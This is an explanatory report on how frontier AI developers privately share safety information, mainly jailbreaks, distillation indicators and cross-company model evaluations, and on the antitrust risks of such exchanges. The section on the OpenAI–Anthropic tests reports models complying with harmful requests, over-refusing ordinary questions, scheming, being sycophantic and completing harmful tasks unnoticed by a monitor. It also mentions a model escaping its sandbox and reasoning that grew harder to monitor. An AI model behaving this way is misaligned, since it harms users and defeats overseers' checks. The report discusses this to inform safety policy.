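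The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, is the fullest account of what members have shared. It mentions security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The forum had used shared material to build test datasets and to write guidance on how models should answer dual-use requests, such as biology or hacking questions that could serve good or bad purposes. The forum planned to bring in frontier developers that aren't members, and to share some tools privately because publishing them would be dangerous.

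The update contains no numbers, so readers cannot tell whether the six companies traded 20 jailbreaks in a year or a thousand a month. In May the forum said that the sharing had led to concrete safety improvements at member companies, but it gave no example that an outsider could check, and it has an interest in showing that its programme works.

The forum hasn't published the text of the agreement. Outsiders don't know which companies contribute most, how quickly a warning goes out, or whether a lawyer reads each message first. The forum says its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property and keep members within antitrust law, but it doesn't explain how. *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), an assessment by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, describes the details of the agreement's implementation and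 use as unclear. The list of permitted uses has since resolved part of that complaint.

In slides for a US government workshop in May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum said it had no part in compulsory incident reporting. It also warned that companies would share less if a sharing scheme accidentally triggered a legal duty to report. That is probably true, but keeping sharing separate from reporting also means that officials can learn little about whether the forum's channel works from the confidential reports California receives.

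The forum has made some of its work public, including a draft scale, released in November 2026, for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, a jailbreak gets four scores from zero to three, and the most important is how much it lets an attacker do that existing tools don't. A jailbreak that helps someone flood a website with traffic may score zero on this measure, since criminals already sell that service. Many companies have their own rating systems, so a private warning about a "serious" jailbreak can mean different things to the sender and the recipient. A shared scale would help, but the forum was taking comments on the draft until 21 December and advised against relying on it before then.

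### Sharing information about distillation

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that by April the three companies had begun sharing information through the forum to detect distillation by Chinese competitors. The article relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. Two months earlier, Anthropic and Google had publicly complained of such copying.

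Little is publicly known about what the companies share privately. The most useful material would probably be the account patterns that Anthropic left out of its September threat report. They would help another developer recognise a company that switches models, as Zhipu did.

The sharing has not stopped the copying. Anthropic's September report attributed about nine times as many exchanges to Alibaba alone as its February accusations had covered in total, and the Alibaba exchanges took place after AI companies had reportedly started working together against copying. These figures can't show whether the sharing helped, because better detection would also raise the count and nobody knows how much copying there would have been without the sharing.

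Distillation differs from the forum's other subjects because it costs developers sales as well as creating a danger. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole (2026), the forum's executive director, made the safety argument to a House subcommittee in June. He said that a copied model can gain the original's abilities without its safeguards, and that if the copy's developer releases it openly, criminals can use it without worrying about being blocked. He also asked the government for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law, and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable, though the sharing had reportedly begun two months earlier.

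### The talks of September 2026

On 15 September 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. He saw no need for an antitrust waiver, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety* reported that an OpenAI spokesperson traced the talks to July, when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American standards body for AI. Hassabis compared the proposed body to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms police themselves under government supervision.

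The three companies had discussed a standards body before Amodei published his essay on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described a plan to launch one, without government oversight, by the end of the year or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) gave the proposed name and noted that FINRA was still the model, although Hassabis had also wanted federal oversight.

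As far as is publicly known, then, the talks were about who should set and enforce standards. No public account describes the companies exchanging test results or details of incidents in these meetings. They may have done so, since it is hard to agree on a standard test for hacking ability without explaining how they test for it now, but that is conjecture. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the consumers who sued over an alleged slowdown based their complaint on the companies' public statements, so their suit reveals little about what the companies said in private.

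### How OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

Much more is known about the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models, because both companies published their findings on 27 August 2025. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's results, and OpenAI (2025) reports OpenAI's.

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic tested OpenAI's general-purpose models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company ran the same tests on its own models for comparison. Each also relaxed some of the external filters that block dangerous requests to its models, because they would have interfered with the tests. The testers used the companies' programming interfaces, so the results don't show how ChatGPT or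 the Claude app would have behaved with their usual protections.

Anthropic had a version of Claude play difficult users and invent unusual situations. Another copy of Claude scored the conversations, usually without knowing which model it was judging. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often cooperated with clearly harmful requests, including for advice on planning terrorist attacks, and in most cases a simple, direct request was enough. OpenAI's o3 did as well as or better than Anthropic's best models on most of the tests, and was the only one of the six that didn't struggle with sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. But it wrongly refused requests in about 4 percent of these extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1 percent for Sonnet 4.

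Another Anthropic test measured whether a model could complete a harmful task without a monitoring program noticing. The Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's. Anthropic attributed most of the difference to its own software, which didn't preserve a model's hidden reasoning between steps and so may have handicapped o3 and o4-mini.

OpenAI tested whether the Claude models would follow a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. Both Claude models matched o3's perfect score at keeping a password secret. They scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini on a set of jailbreaks, but OpenAI's staff checked the answers by hand and concluded that most of the gap came from errors by the automatic grader. The Claude models were most vulnerable to questions about how people used to carry out a harmful act. They declined to answer factual questions up to 70 percent of the time,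 while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more things up. In OpenAI's tests for scheming, or secretly working against the people in charge, o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates.

Both companies warned against treating the results as exact comparisons, since each knew its own models better and had built its tests around them. But the exercise was more informative than comparing two system cards, because each company ran its tests on both companies' models.

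The two companies exchanged results before publishing to reduce the risk of a serious misunderstanding. Anthropic removed dangerous details, such as the steps for processing a biological weapon, from the conversations it published. Apart from such material, the companies seem to have published most of what mattered, and they probably withheld little for a private exchange between rivals.

### Why they tested only released models

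Felstead guessed that the companies used released models because they feared regulators. The guess fits Anthropic's earlier call for regulators to issue antitrust guidance, but neither company gave this reason when it published, and there are at least three other explanations.

Anthropic's tests didn't include GPT-5, which OpenAI hadn't released yet. The release date doesn't explain much, since OpenAI launched the model in early August, about a month after the tests ended, and presumably had a version that Anthropic could have tried. Developers do give early access to outside testers such as METR and Apollo Research, but those testers don't sell competing models.

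Convenience also affected which models Anthropic tested. It wanted to use its existing tools with few changes, and it chose OpenAI models that it thought were representative of the most widely used. It left out o3-pro, a more powerful model already on sale, because Anthropic's tools didn't work well with the interface o3-pro required. An unreleased model could have caused more problems of this kind.

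A company might also refuse to show its closest rival a product it is about to launch, whatever the law says. Relations between OpenAI and Anthropic were tense enough that Anthropic later cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude (Zeff, 2025, *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*). Commercial secrecy seems at least as likely a reason as antitrust law, but either would have led to the same choice of models, so we can't tell from that choice which it was. If secrecy was the main reason, clearer legal guidance wouldn't persuade companies to share unreleased models.

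### Five possible additions

These cases suggest five things that a private exchange could add to what developers publish. The public evidence for them varies:

| Possible addition | Has it happened? |
|---|---|
| Earlier notice | Yes, in several cases |
| Finer detail | Yes, according to the forum |
| Information about unreleased models | No known case, so this is conjecture |
| Failures that nobody wants to publish | No known case, so this is conjecture |
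| Answers to a rival's questions | Partly, in the joint tests |

Private exchanges can give developers earlier notice than the public record does. Anthropic warned the other developers affected by the covert virology platform before it published the case, and OpenAI and Anthropic saw each other's test results before the public did. Even before the 2025 agreement, the forum had arranged briefings for researchers at other companies on jailbreaks that Anthropic published and on OpenAI's threat reports. The forum didn't say whether these briefings took place before publication, so they may have provided more explanation rather than earlier notice.

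In November 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and eight other AI companies signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security", committing to provide early warnings, among other things. Google and Meta hadn't signed, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

Private exchanges can include details that would help attackers if published. Suppose a developer reports publicly that attackers got past its safeguards by pretending to test a client's security. Another developer can try the idea on its own model, but it has to guess the wording. If it privately receives 500 prompts that worked, it can run them all overnight and count how many succeed. The collections of jailbreaks that forum members have shared would make such a test possible.

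Some detail doesn't have to stay private, however. Anthropic has been releasing its own test materials, including the test of hidden harmful tasks, for other developers to use. Bowman and colleagues argued that open release could reach more developers than working closely with one rival, which takes a lot of organising. They expected joint exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing.

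**Unreleased models.** The agreement's third category seems to allow a developer to warn others that a model still in training has become dangerously good at hacking. The forum announced that members had shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, which would include this category, but all its examples concerned flaws and defences rather than what a model could do. The joint tests involved only released models. When OpenAI suspected in August 2026 that Astra had reached the Critical level, it said so publicly, and there is no public evidence that it gave rivals its test methods early.

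Information about unreleased models may be the most important thing private exchanges add for safety, because developers may never publish system cards for models they never release. It is also the addition most likely to reveal a company's product plans.

Private exchanges could tell companies about safety techniques that failed. Failures rarely get a paper, so another company may spend months trying the same thing. Bowman and colleagues wrote that much of the work on testing alignment happens inside companies, which publish it late or not at all. The forum considers voluntary sharing the better channel for near misses that companies aren't legally required to report. Both points show that companies have unpublished information to share, but not that they have shared it.

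Private exchanges may not reveal much that companies withhold from the public. A company that hides a failure to protect its reputation might tell a rival in confidence, but it may fear that the rival will use the information to win customers. The forum has acknowledged that people share less when they expect a penalty, a lawsuit or a competitive disadvantage. In the one case where two developers closely examined each other's weaknesses, they published the embarrassing results.

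In a private exchange, a company can ask a rival questions that a system card may not answer, such as why a score fell. During the joint tests, Anthropic ran most of its conversations through a text-only set-up that it had designed for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes in using tools in about 6 percent of all the transcripts, almost certainly because of that set-up. An OpenAI engineer could probably have suggested a better one in a few minutes, but it isn't known whether Anthropic asked. The companies did help each other by relaxing their filters, and Anthropic thanked three OpenAI employees for making the exercise possible.

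Some questions would go much deeper, such as why Astra's written reasoning became harder to monitor during training. A lawyer can review a document before it leaves the company, but not an answer an engineer gives on a call.

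## Is the unpublished remainder the competitively sensitive part?

On a call like that, an engineer could let slip a jailbreak, a test score and a launch date within a minute. All three would belong to the unpublished remainder, but the rival's pricing manager would have no use for the jailbreak. The remainder therefore holds most of the competitively sensitive safety information, though much of it isn't sensitive. Which parts are sensitive depends on the kind of information and on what the developer has already published.

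### Dangerous information and competitively sensitive information

Information is dangerous if somebody could use it to hurt people, and competitively sensitive if it helps a rival anticipate a company's business decisions. A single fact can be both, but the two problems call for opposite treatment.

A working jailbreak does the most harm in public, where criminals can find it, and little when shared with a rival's security team, which will use it to fix its own model. A launch date damages competition when only rivals know it, because customers can't respond, but is harmless once it is public. Sharing a secret only with rivals therefore avoids most of the danger that publishing it might create, but may create a competitive problem that publishing would remove.

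The two kinds of secret also stay sensitive for different lengths of time. A launch date stops being sensitive on launch day. A jailbreak stays dangerous until developers fix the flaw, and instructions for making a virus more contagious could stay dangerous for decades.

Developers also withhold information because it is embarrassing. Suppose a company finds that its filter misses a third of the requests it should block, and tells only its competitors. If a competitor used this to win customers, that would be competition, which antitrust law encourages. The antitrust concern would be an agreement among the developers never to mention one another's failures, because customers would then not know which product was safer, even though the developers did.

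Outsiders often can't tell which reason applies. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that companies should withhold some safety research because publishing it would be harmful, but asks for better ways to distinguish this from "unjustified hoarding". A developer can describe almost any failed test as too dangerous to publish, and readers who haven't seen the test can't check that claim.

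### What the remainder contains

The table below applies the four questions from the court cases and guidelines to nine kinds of unpublished information. "Valuable" means commercially valuable to the developer that holds it. The ratings in the last column are estimates based on cases from other industries, and they assume an exchange between two leading developers.

| Information | Why developers withhold it | How old? | How specific? | Already public? | Forward-looking? | Risk to competition |
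|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit details, such as working jailbreak prompts | Dangerous, sometimes embarrassing | Current until fixed | Often affects several companies' models | The general trick, sometimes | No | Low |
| Threat indicators | Dangerous, because attackers would adapt | Current, but soon stale | About the attacker | A few | No | Low |
| Evaluation methods | Partly dangerous, partly valuable | Ages slowly | One developer's way of testing | In outline | Rarely | Low to medium |
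| Results on unreleased models | Valuable, often dangerous, sometimes embarrassing | Current | One model | Rarely before release | Yes | High |
| Release timing | Valuable | Current | One model | Not before the announcement | Entirely | High |
| Safeguard performance | Dangerous, embarrassing and valuable | Current | One product | Headline figures | Only for planned changes | Medium |
| Compute data | Valuable | Current | One company | Very little | Yes, as a hint about the next model | High |
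| Safety spending | Valuable, sometimes embarrassing | Often last year's | One company | Rarely | Budgets are, past spending isn't | Medium |
| Customer records | Private and valuable | Current | Individual customers | No | Partly, as a guide to who may buy | High |

Developers withhold exploit details and threat indicators mainly because the information is dangerous, and both have low competitive sensitivity. They withhold release timing purely for commercial reasons, and its competitive sensitivity is high. Results on unreleased models are the difficult case, because a developer may have both reasons to withhold them and other developers may badly need the information.

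### The case that the remainder is the sensitive part

The remainder is unpublished by definition, so every item in it gets the riskier answer to one of the four questions, whether the information is public. Most items also get the riskier answer on age and specificity, because developers want to tell each other about current problems, and a message about a safety problem usually concerns one company's model. A lawyer who considered only those three questions would find most of the remainder worrying.

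There are also few firms. OECD staff explain that when a handful of companies supply most of a market, each gives more weight to predicting what the others will do, so a disclosure can change behaviour more than it would among hundreds of sellers.

European law gives this side its strongest support. *Standalone Information Exchange* (Murray, 2024) reviews the arguments that failed in the case of the Portuguese banks that had told one another about their lending terms. Some of the exchanges were only occasional, but the EU's Court of Justice held that a single contact may be enough to remove a rival's uncertainty. It also held that sharing one component of a loan's price, in this case the credit spread, is enough. Nor did it matter that the changes were about to take effect and a rival would have needed weeks to adjust its own rates, because sharing the information before it took effect or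 became public was enough.

That last answer is uncomfortable for AI developers, because earlier notice is the best-documented thing that private exchanges add to the public record. Developers couldn't rely on a legal duty to publish, either. The law required the Portuguese banks to give consumers some information, but as Murray explains, such a duty doesn't protect a company that shares more than the law requires or shares it before the duty applies. If a developer sent a European rival its California transparency report three weeks before the release, the argument that everyone was going to see it anyway would be weak. However, the banks' information was about lending rates, and a safety report has much less to do with price.

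Felstead notes that a developer with access to a competitor's unreleased model may also be able to infer market-sensitive information from it. A team testing the model for dangerous behaviour will notice how well it writes code and how fast it answers. An expert might guess from the speed roughly what the model costs to run, which limits how low its owner can set the price.

Exchanging test results could also lead developers to avoid competing with each other. Felstead describes a risk that companies settle into different specialities, such as one selling to businesses and another to consumers. He thinks this could look suspect even without an explicit agreement if it reduces the overlap between them. Suppose two developers compare detailed results on their next models, and one sees that it will be far behind in programming and far ahead in biology. It may then move staff from programming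 to biology. It could do the same after reading the other's system card, but by then it would already have spent months competing.

### The case that much of it is harmless

Whether a secret is competitively sensitive depends on its subject. If the subject is remote from competition, the rating on the other questions matters little. A simple check is to ask which department of a rival company could act on the information. The Frontier Model Forum wants "actionable information" to reach "the right sets of actors". The engineers who maintain a rival's filters can act on a set of 500 jailbreak prompts, but the people who set its prices or choose its launch dates can do nothing with them, even though the prompts are secret and only a day old.

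American enforcers have treated technical security information in much the same way. According to Mondaq's summary, their 2014 statement on cybersecurity distinguished indicators, threat signatures and defensive measures from information about price, output, customers, costs and strategic plans. The agencies thought that properly designed sharing of the technical information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They were writing about attacks on computer networks, and a prompt that makes a model explain how to build a weapon is different, but it has equally little to do with price.

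Evaluation methods are closer to competition, because a good test is expensive to build and a rival that receives one saves money. But receiving a test doesn't help the rival predict what the developer will do. The Court of Justice accepted that sharing the best management or production methods could help competition, but refused to extend this to confidential information about a company's intentions. In AI, that reasoning would allow a developer to tell a rival how it tests a model's hacking ability, but would be a reason for caution about sharing the next model's score.

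The Court was also less concerned about past data. The banks had exchanged figures for the loans they made in the previous month, and the judges thought these figures alone were unlikely to reveal any bank's intentions. An account of how a retired model escaped its sandbox should carry even less antitrust risk.

Safeguard performance is harder to classify. Attackers want to know how many dangerous requests a filter misses, while customers care more about how many harmless ones it blocks, because frequent refusals of ordinary work make the product worse. If a developer privately tells a rival that its current filter wrongly blocks 2 percent of requests, the rival learns something it could probably have measured by buying a subscription. If the developer says it will halve that figure next month, it reveals a planned improvement to its product.

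### Threat indicators and the fear of antitrust law

Developers have been nervous about threat indicators, which is odd if the indicators are harmless. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's director, told Congress that members had to take a "fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and that they hadn't discussed how to counter it at all.

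The material that would help identify distillation is mostly technical. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, listed account indicators, network origins, behavioural patterns and hashed prompts. Hashing turns a text into a short code that cannot practically be reversed. By comparing codes, two companies can find out that they received the same prompt from the same suspicious customer without showing each other the prompt. This information seems unlikely to help anyone set a price.

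Countering distillation is riskier because it may require the companies to act together. A Just Security article describes one possibility, in which developers first release their strongest models only to trusted partners. Since a Chinese company could copy any comparable American model, this would work only if all the developers did it, and an agreement to limit releases could look like a restriction of output. The members' caution therefore seems to reflect a sensible distinction between sharing facts and making decisions together. The Just Security article's writers had also worked on a legislative proposal to protect this kind of cooperation, so they had some reason to present fear of antitrust law as the main obstacle.

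The indicators themselves also pose a risk, because the companies suspected of distillation, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, compete with American developers, who could use a list of those companies' accounts to shut them out. If each developer decides for itself whom to ban, the list resembles the money-transfer companies' database of dropped agents, which the FTC's staff accepted. But developers that agreed to refuse the same customers would have to justify the refusal as well as the list.

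### A launch in one of twelve weeks

Suppose a developer, Alder, is preparing a new model, and its rival Birch thinks the launch is equally likely in any of the next twelve weeks. Alder then tells Birch privately, as a safety courtesy, that final evaluations began this week. Alder's past system cards show that it has always released a model two, three or four weeks after starting final evaluations, with each delay equally common.

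Birch can now rule out nine of the twelve weeks. Information theory measures this gain in bits, where each bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities. Going from twelve weeks to six takes one bit and going from six to three takes another, so Birch has gained log₂(12 ÷ 3) = 2 bits.

Changing one fact at a time shows where the two bits come from:

| What Birch has | Weeks still possible | Gain |
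|---|---|---|
| The public record of past delays, without the notice | 12 | 0 bits |
| The notice, with no record of past delays | 12 | 0 bits |
| The notice and the record | 3 | 2 bits |
| A jailbreak signature and the record | 12 | 0 bits |
| The notice and the record, after the press has correctly reported the same three weeks | 3 | 0 bits |
| The notice and the record, after the launch | 1 | 0 bits |

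The second row assumes that without a record Birch would think any delay from one to twelve weeks equally likely. Neither the notice nor the record helps Birch on its own. Alder published the record to inform customers, and it was harmless until somebody supplied the starting date. The notice is a single sentence and looks like routine safety news. A reviewer who asked only how much the notice added to the public baseline would probably approve it.

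The jailbreak signature doesn't help Birch predict Alder's launch date, because Alder might have found the jailbreak in any week, regardless of when it planned to launch. Once Alder has launched, the notice doesn't help either, because Birch already knows the date.

Even two bits of information could cost customers money. Suppose Birch offers a discount until Alder's launch, to sign up customers before they can try the new model, and the discount saves them $5 million a week. If Birch has no idea of the date, it has to start in the first week. The discount then lasts 6.5 weeks on average and saves customers $32.5 million. If Alder always sends a notice, Birch can wait until the second week after the notice, the earliest week in which Alder might launch. The discount then lasts two weeks on average and saves customers $10 million. Customers lose $22.5 million on average, although Birch hasn't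 agreed to anything and Alder may never find out about the loss.

Under a standing promise to send notices, companies would learn something even in weeks when nobody sends one. If Birch has heard nothing by this week, the evaluations can start next week at the earliest, so Alder can't launch for at least three weeks. This rules out only two of the twelve weeks, which gives Birch about a quarter of a bit of information. But Birch can be sure that Alder won't launch in those two weeks, so it can keep its prices up without risk.

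Bits measure how much a message reduces uncertainty, which is a poor guide to how much harm it causes. Birch would also gain two bits by learning which of four cities will host a safety conference. Less information also doesn't always mean more competition. The OECD's staff describe a 2025 study of Australian petrol retailers by Byrne and colleagues, in which one chain lost access to a price-sharing platform that its rivals still used. Margins rose, apparently because a chain that couldn't follow its rivals' prices closely was in effect committed to charging more. The Alder and Birch example shows only that a harmless-looking message can be informative, and whether customers suffer depends on how the rival uses it.

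### How regular are real launches?

Real launches are less regular than Alder's. Two intervals from 2026 fall near the invented range. METR began testing Claude Opus 5.5 at least two weeks before its release, and OpenAI warned that GPT-6 Astra might be Critical, then published the model's system card 27 days later. But two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and a developer that finds a serious problem in its final tests may postpone the launch by months. A careful rival would treat a private notice as a strong hint that a launch is coming.

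Government policy could make the intervals more predictable. According to Just Security, an executive order has called for a "voluntary" 30-day government review before the release of new frontier models. If developers routinely follow this, a rival that hears privately that a model has gone to the government will know that the launch is probably about a month away. A fixed review period helps safety by giving officials time to test, but it also makes the review's start date almost as sensitive as the launch date. Companies may be slower to notice this because the start of a safety review sounds like safety information.

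### Judging private information together with the public record

The press report in the example above illustrates the OECD staff's point that extra disclosure usually matters less where much is already public. The press had already published what the notice would have revealed, so the notice was redundant. The record of past delays made the notice more revealing, because it showed Birch how long the last stage takes but not when that stage began. A large public baseline can therefore make a private exchange either less or more revealing, and the amount of public information alone doesn't determine which.

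The EU Court of Justice's *The exchange of information over a period of more than ten years* (2024), a press release on the Portuguese case, defines strategic information as information that may reveal a competitor's strategy "once combined with other information that is already known". The Court reasoned that the banks' loan figures were unlikely to reveal anything on their own, but that a bank could combine them with other figures, some freely available, to work out what its competitors intended. Murray calls this approach a "reality test" that looks beyond the information exchanged. The Court left the Portuguese judges to decide whether the figures really revealed competitors' intentions in this way.

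American courts don't use the same formula, but their approach allows for the same argument. The cardboard box makers exchanged only information that other sources hadn't supplied, and the Supreme Court still held the exchange unlawful. Mayer Brown sees a clear rule in the recent hotel software cases but acknowledges a "gray-zone" for tools that mix a company's own analysis with data from across the market.

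Safety frameworks make the problem especially likely in AI, because rivals can read in them how a developer will respond to a test result. Suppose OpenAI told Google privately that its next model had tested as Critical in biology. Google could look up what OpenAI has promised to do in that case and guess that the model would launch late, or to fewer customers. Without the framework, Google would still learn that the model was dangerous, but much less about when and to whom OpenAI would sell it. A private test result reveals more about a developer's plans when its published commitments are more precise.

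Making frameworks vaguer for this reason would be a mistake, because customers and regulators also rely on them. It makes more sense to treat a private result that would trigger a published commitment as a statement about the product launch.

Timing also matters. The OECD's staff summarise a 2022 model by the economist Spector in which reliable sales figures become public only after a delay. Firms that tell one another their sales in the meantime can sustain collusion, even though nobody can check what they say, because they notice shifts in market share sooner and can correct them without a price war. Spector's model concerns sales, and a developer's launches are much less frequent, but the structure is similar because a private notice about an AI model also comes before a public document.

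A legal reviewer therefore has to read each message alongside the developer's published documents and the messages it has already sent, which is difficult when an urgent warning needs clearing outside working hours.

### What lawyers say about capabilities and release dates

The lawyers who have written about AI mostly agree with the ratings in the table. Felstead worries that sharing release dates or pricing plans could lead to tacit coordination or weaken rivalry. He thinks that testing one another's models for flaws and sharing incident reports are unlikely to raise serious concerns, and that courts would probably uphold most such cooperation under the rule of reason. He wrote in Lawfare that he expected more antitrust uncertainty once a collaboration needed access to unreleased models or proprietary safety research.

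Mondaq also treats capabilities and release timing as sensitive, because they may bear on output, product design and strategy. Its list includes technical standards too, which seems to conflict with the low-to-medium rating for evaluation methods. But describing a method is different from agreeing to use it. Two developers can explain to each other how they test for hacking ability and still test as they like, but if they agree that everyone should use one test, they could choose one that newcomers can't afford or that makes their own models look safe. A low-risk conversation about methods can therefore become high-risk if it leads to an agreement on standards. One of the experts consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned of a "long history" of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications".

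Release timing is also sensitive because it can be used as evidence of an agreement between rivals. A later Lawfare article argues that a coordinated pause may be the industry's most valuable safety measure and the one most likely to raise antitrust concerns. Companies could hardly coordinate a pause without telling each other how far along their models were. If rivals exchanged launch dates and then all launched late, a court might infer that they had agreed to slow down, even if each had its own reasons.

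The subscribers who sued over an alleged slowdown already make a version of this argument, using only public statements. According to the Associated Press, they claim that an agreement for progress to be "slower than competition would otherwise produce" harms consumers. They treat the pace of development as something companies compete on, like price. If a court accepts this, information that helps a rival predict the pace, including release dates and test results on unreleased models, will look more sensitive than it does now. Private messages about evaluation schedules would then help the plaintiffs, whatever the companies meant by them.

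The companies' leaders have disagreed about how much antitrust protection they need. Amodei wrote that the government should at least issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, while Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption to start work. They may both have been right about different conversations, since a waiver would make little difference to two security teams exchanging jailbreaks but could matter a great deal to executives discussing when their next models will be ready.

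### When rivals don't need the sensitive information

Some sensitive information is useful for safety but not to a rival's safety team. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) argues that outside testers can prepare better if they know when a model will finish training, and that governments could use the warning to ready police and cybersecurity services. An institute that has to find staff and computers for two weeks of tests needs the date, and it doesn't sell a competing model. A rival developer that only wants to protect its own customers can usually do without it.

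The same is true of many warnings about unreleased models. Suppose Alder discovers that a user can get its next model to write malware by claiming to be a teacher. Birch needs to know the trick so it can try it on its own models. It doesn't need to know that Alder found the problem in an unreleased model, or how well that model did on the rest of the test.

A model that a developer withholds because it is too dangerous is much harder to deal with. Other developers may be about to build something similar, and a private account could be the only one they get of what went wrong, how the model was trained and how capable it was. But they would also learn that a competing product isn't coming, which would give them less reason to hurry or cut prices. Removing the commercially useful part would mean hiding the model's existence, which would make the warning much weaker.

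## Can published safety statements themselves raise antitrust problems?

A developer that publicly announced it was holding back a dangerous model would inform customers as well as rivals, which would answer the main objection to telling only rivals. But the rivals would still learn that they had less reason to hurry. Companies can also use public announcements to propose coordination to one another, and antitrust enforcers have brought cases over such announcements.

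### How rivals can bargain in public

In December 1992 the Justice Department sued eight airlines and the Airline Tariff Publishing Company, which collected fares and sent them to the airlines and to travel agents' computer systems. An airline could file a fare with a "first ticket date", the day it would go on sale.

Suppose an airline wants to raise a fare from $200 to $240. It files the increase with a first ticket date two weeks away, so it loses no passengers while it waits for rivals to respond. If they file the same increase for the same date, it lets the new fare take effect. If one files $220 instead, the airline can revise its own fare. If none follows, it withdraws the increase. The filings work as an offer and replies, even though the airlines never contact each other directly.

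The department alleged that the airlines had used the system in this way to agree on fares. A travel agent could see the filings, but passengers had little use for a fare that nobody could buy yet and that might never take effect. The last of the airlines settled in 1994 without admitting wrongdoing, and the airlines agreed to stop announcing most fares in advance. They could still advertise a sale's end date, which passengers could act on.

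The FTC's case against Valassis, settled in 2006, concerned one company's public statements. Valassis and News America published nearly all the coupon booklets in American Sunday newspapers, and they had been fighting a price war. In July 2004, on a public call with stock analysts, Valassis's chief executive said the company would stop trying to win back market share and would raise its prices, but would resume the price war if News America didn't quickly show that it would do the same. The FTC alleged that Valassis knew its rival would be following the call, and that the analysts didn't need so much detail.

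News America didn't accept, so the two companies had no agreement and Section 1 of the Sherman Act didn't apply. The FTC relied instead on the FTC Act's ban on unfair methods of competition, which can cover an invitation that the other side ignores. Only the FTC can enforce that ban, so customers can't use it to sue for triple damages over a similar invitation.

A company that announces its own plans normally breaks neither law. It may say that it will raise prices, close a factory or delay a product, and its rivals may decide to follow. Under Section 1, a plaintiff has to show that the rivals followed by agreement, which can be very hard even when the sequence looks suspicious. In October 2008 the chief executive of AirTran told analysts that the airline had not introduced a fee for a first checked bag, mainly because Delta, its largest competitor in Atlanta, hadn't done so. Delta announced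 a fee two weeks later, and AirTran followed within days. Passengers sued, and a judge let the case go ahead in 2010. In 2017 he ruled for the airlines because the evidence did not rule out that each had decided for itself.

EU enforcers have looked closely at whether an announcement binds the company that makes it. Container shipping lines used to announce price increases several weeks ahead, giving the amount of the increase but not the total price. They often didn't charge the full increase. The European Commission was concerned that the announcements helped the lines test one another's intentions and were of little use to customers. In 2016 the lines promised to include the main elements of the total price in their announcements and to treat the announced prices as maximums.

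### Safety frameworks that depend on rivals

Most of a safety framework describes what a developer will do regardless of its rivals, but a few passages make its conduct depend on what those rivals do.

In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might lower its own requirements if another developer released a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the other developer had done so and judge that lowering the requirements wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer".

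Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that some safeguards do little good unless the whole industry adopts them, and that its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same.

Anthropic's policy has changed more. A footnote in its 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, applies similar reasoning to the pace of development. Anthropic previously promised to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Now it may delay a model when it believes it has a significant lead over competitors, but it no longer promises to stop when a rival is close behind. The policy also separates the measures Anthropic will take on its own from those it recommends for the whole industry.

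Unlike AirTran's remark and Valassis's offer, these clauses mainly describe when a developer would do less for safety and release its products sooner. Responding to a rival by competing harder seldom violates antitrust law.

Published safety statements could still discourage competition indirectly. Economists have long noticed that a shop's promise to match any lower price can keep prices up, because a rival that cuts its price gains few customers. Suppose skipping a round of tests would put a developer two months ahead of OpenAI. If OpenAI has already said that it might relax its own requirements in response, the developer can expect a smaller lead and has less reason to skip the tests. This would be good for safety, but it would also weaken competition to release models sooner. The effect is probably weak, because OpenAI has promised to remain more protective than the other developer and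 would need time to confirm what that developer had done.

OpenAI's clause therefore mainly informs the public. Customers and governments can learn from it how the company's protections could weaken, and it requires a public notice if they do. Anthropic's clause also informs the public, since people who had relied on the old promise to pause needed to know it was gone. But it gives rivals some information about Anthropic's plans too. A developer that knows it is far behind can infer that Anthropic might wait, while one that has nearly caught up can infer that Anthropic probably won't. Neither can work out a date, because Anthropic decides for itself what counts as a significant lead and how large the risk is.

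California's SB 53 gives large developers a lawful reason to publish a framework, but it does not require them to explain how they would respond to competitors. An enforcer could therefore reasonably ask why a developer had included that explanation.

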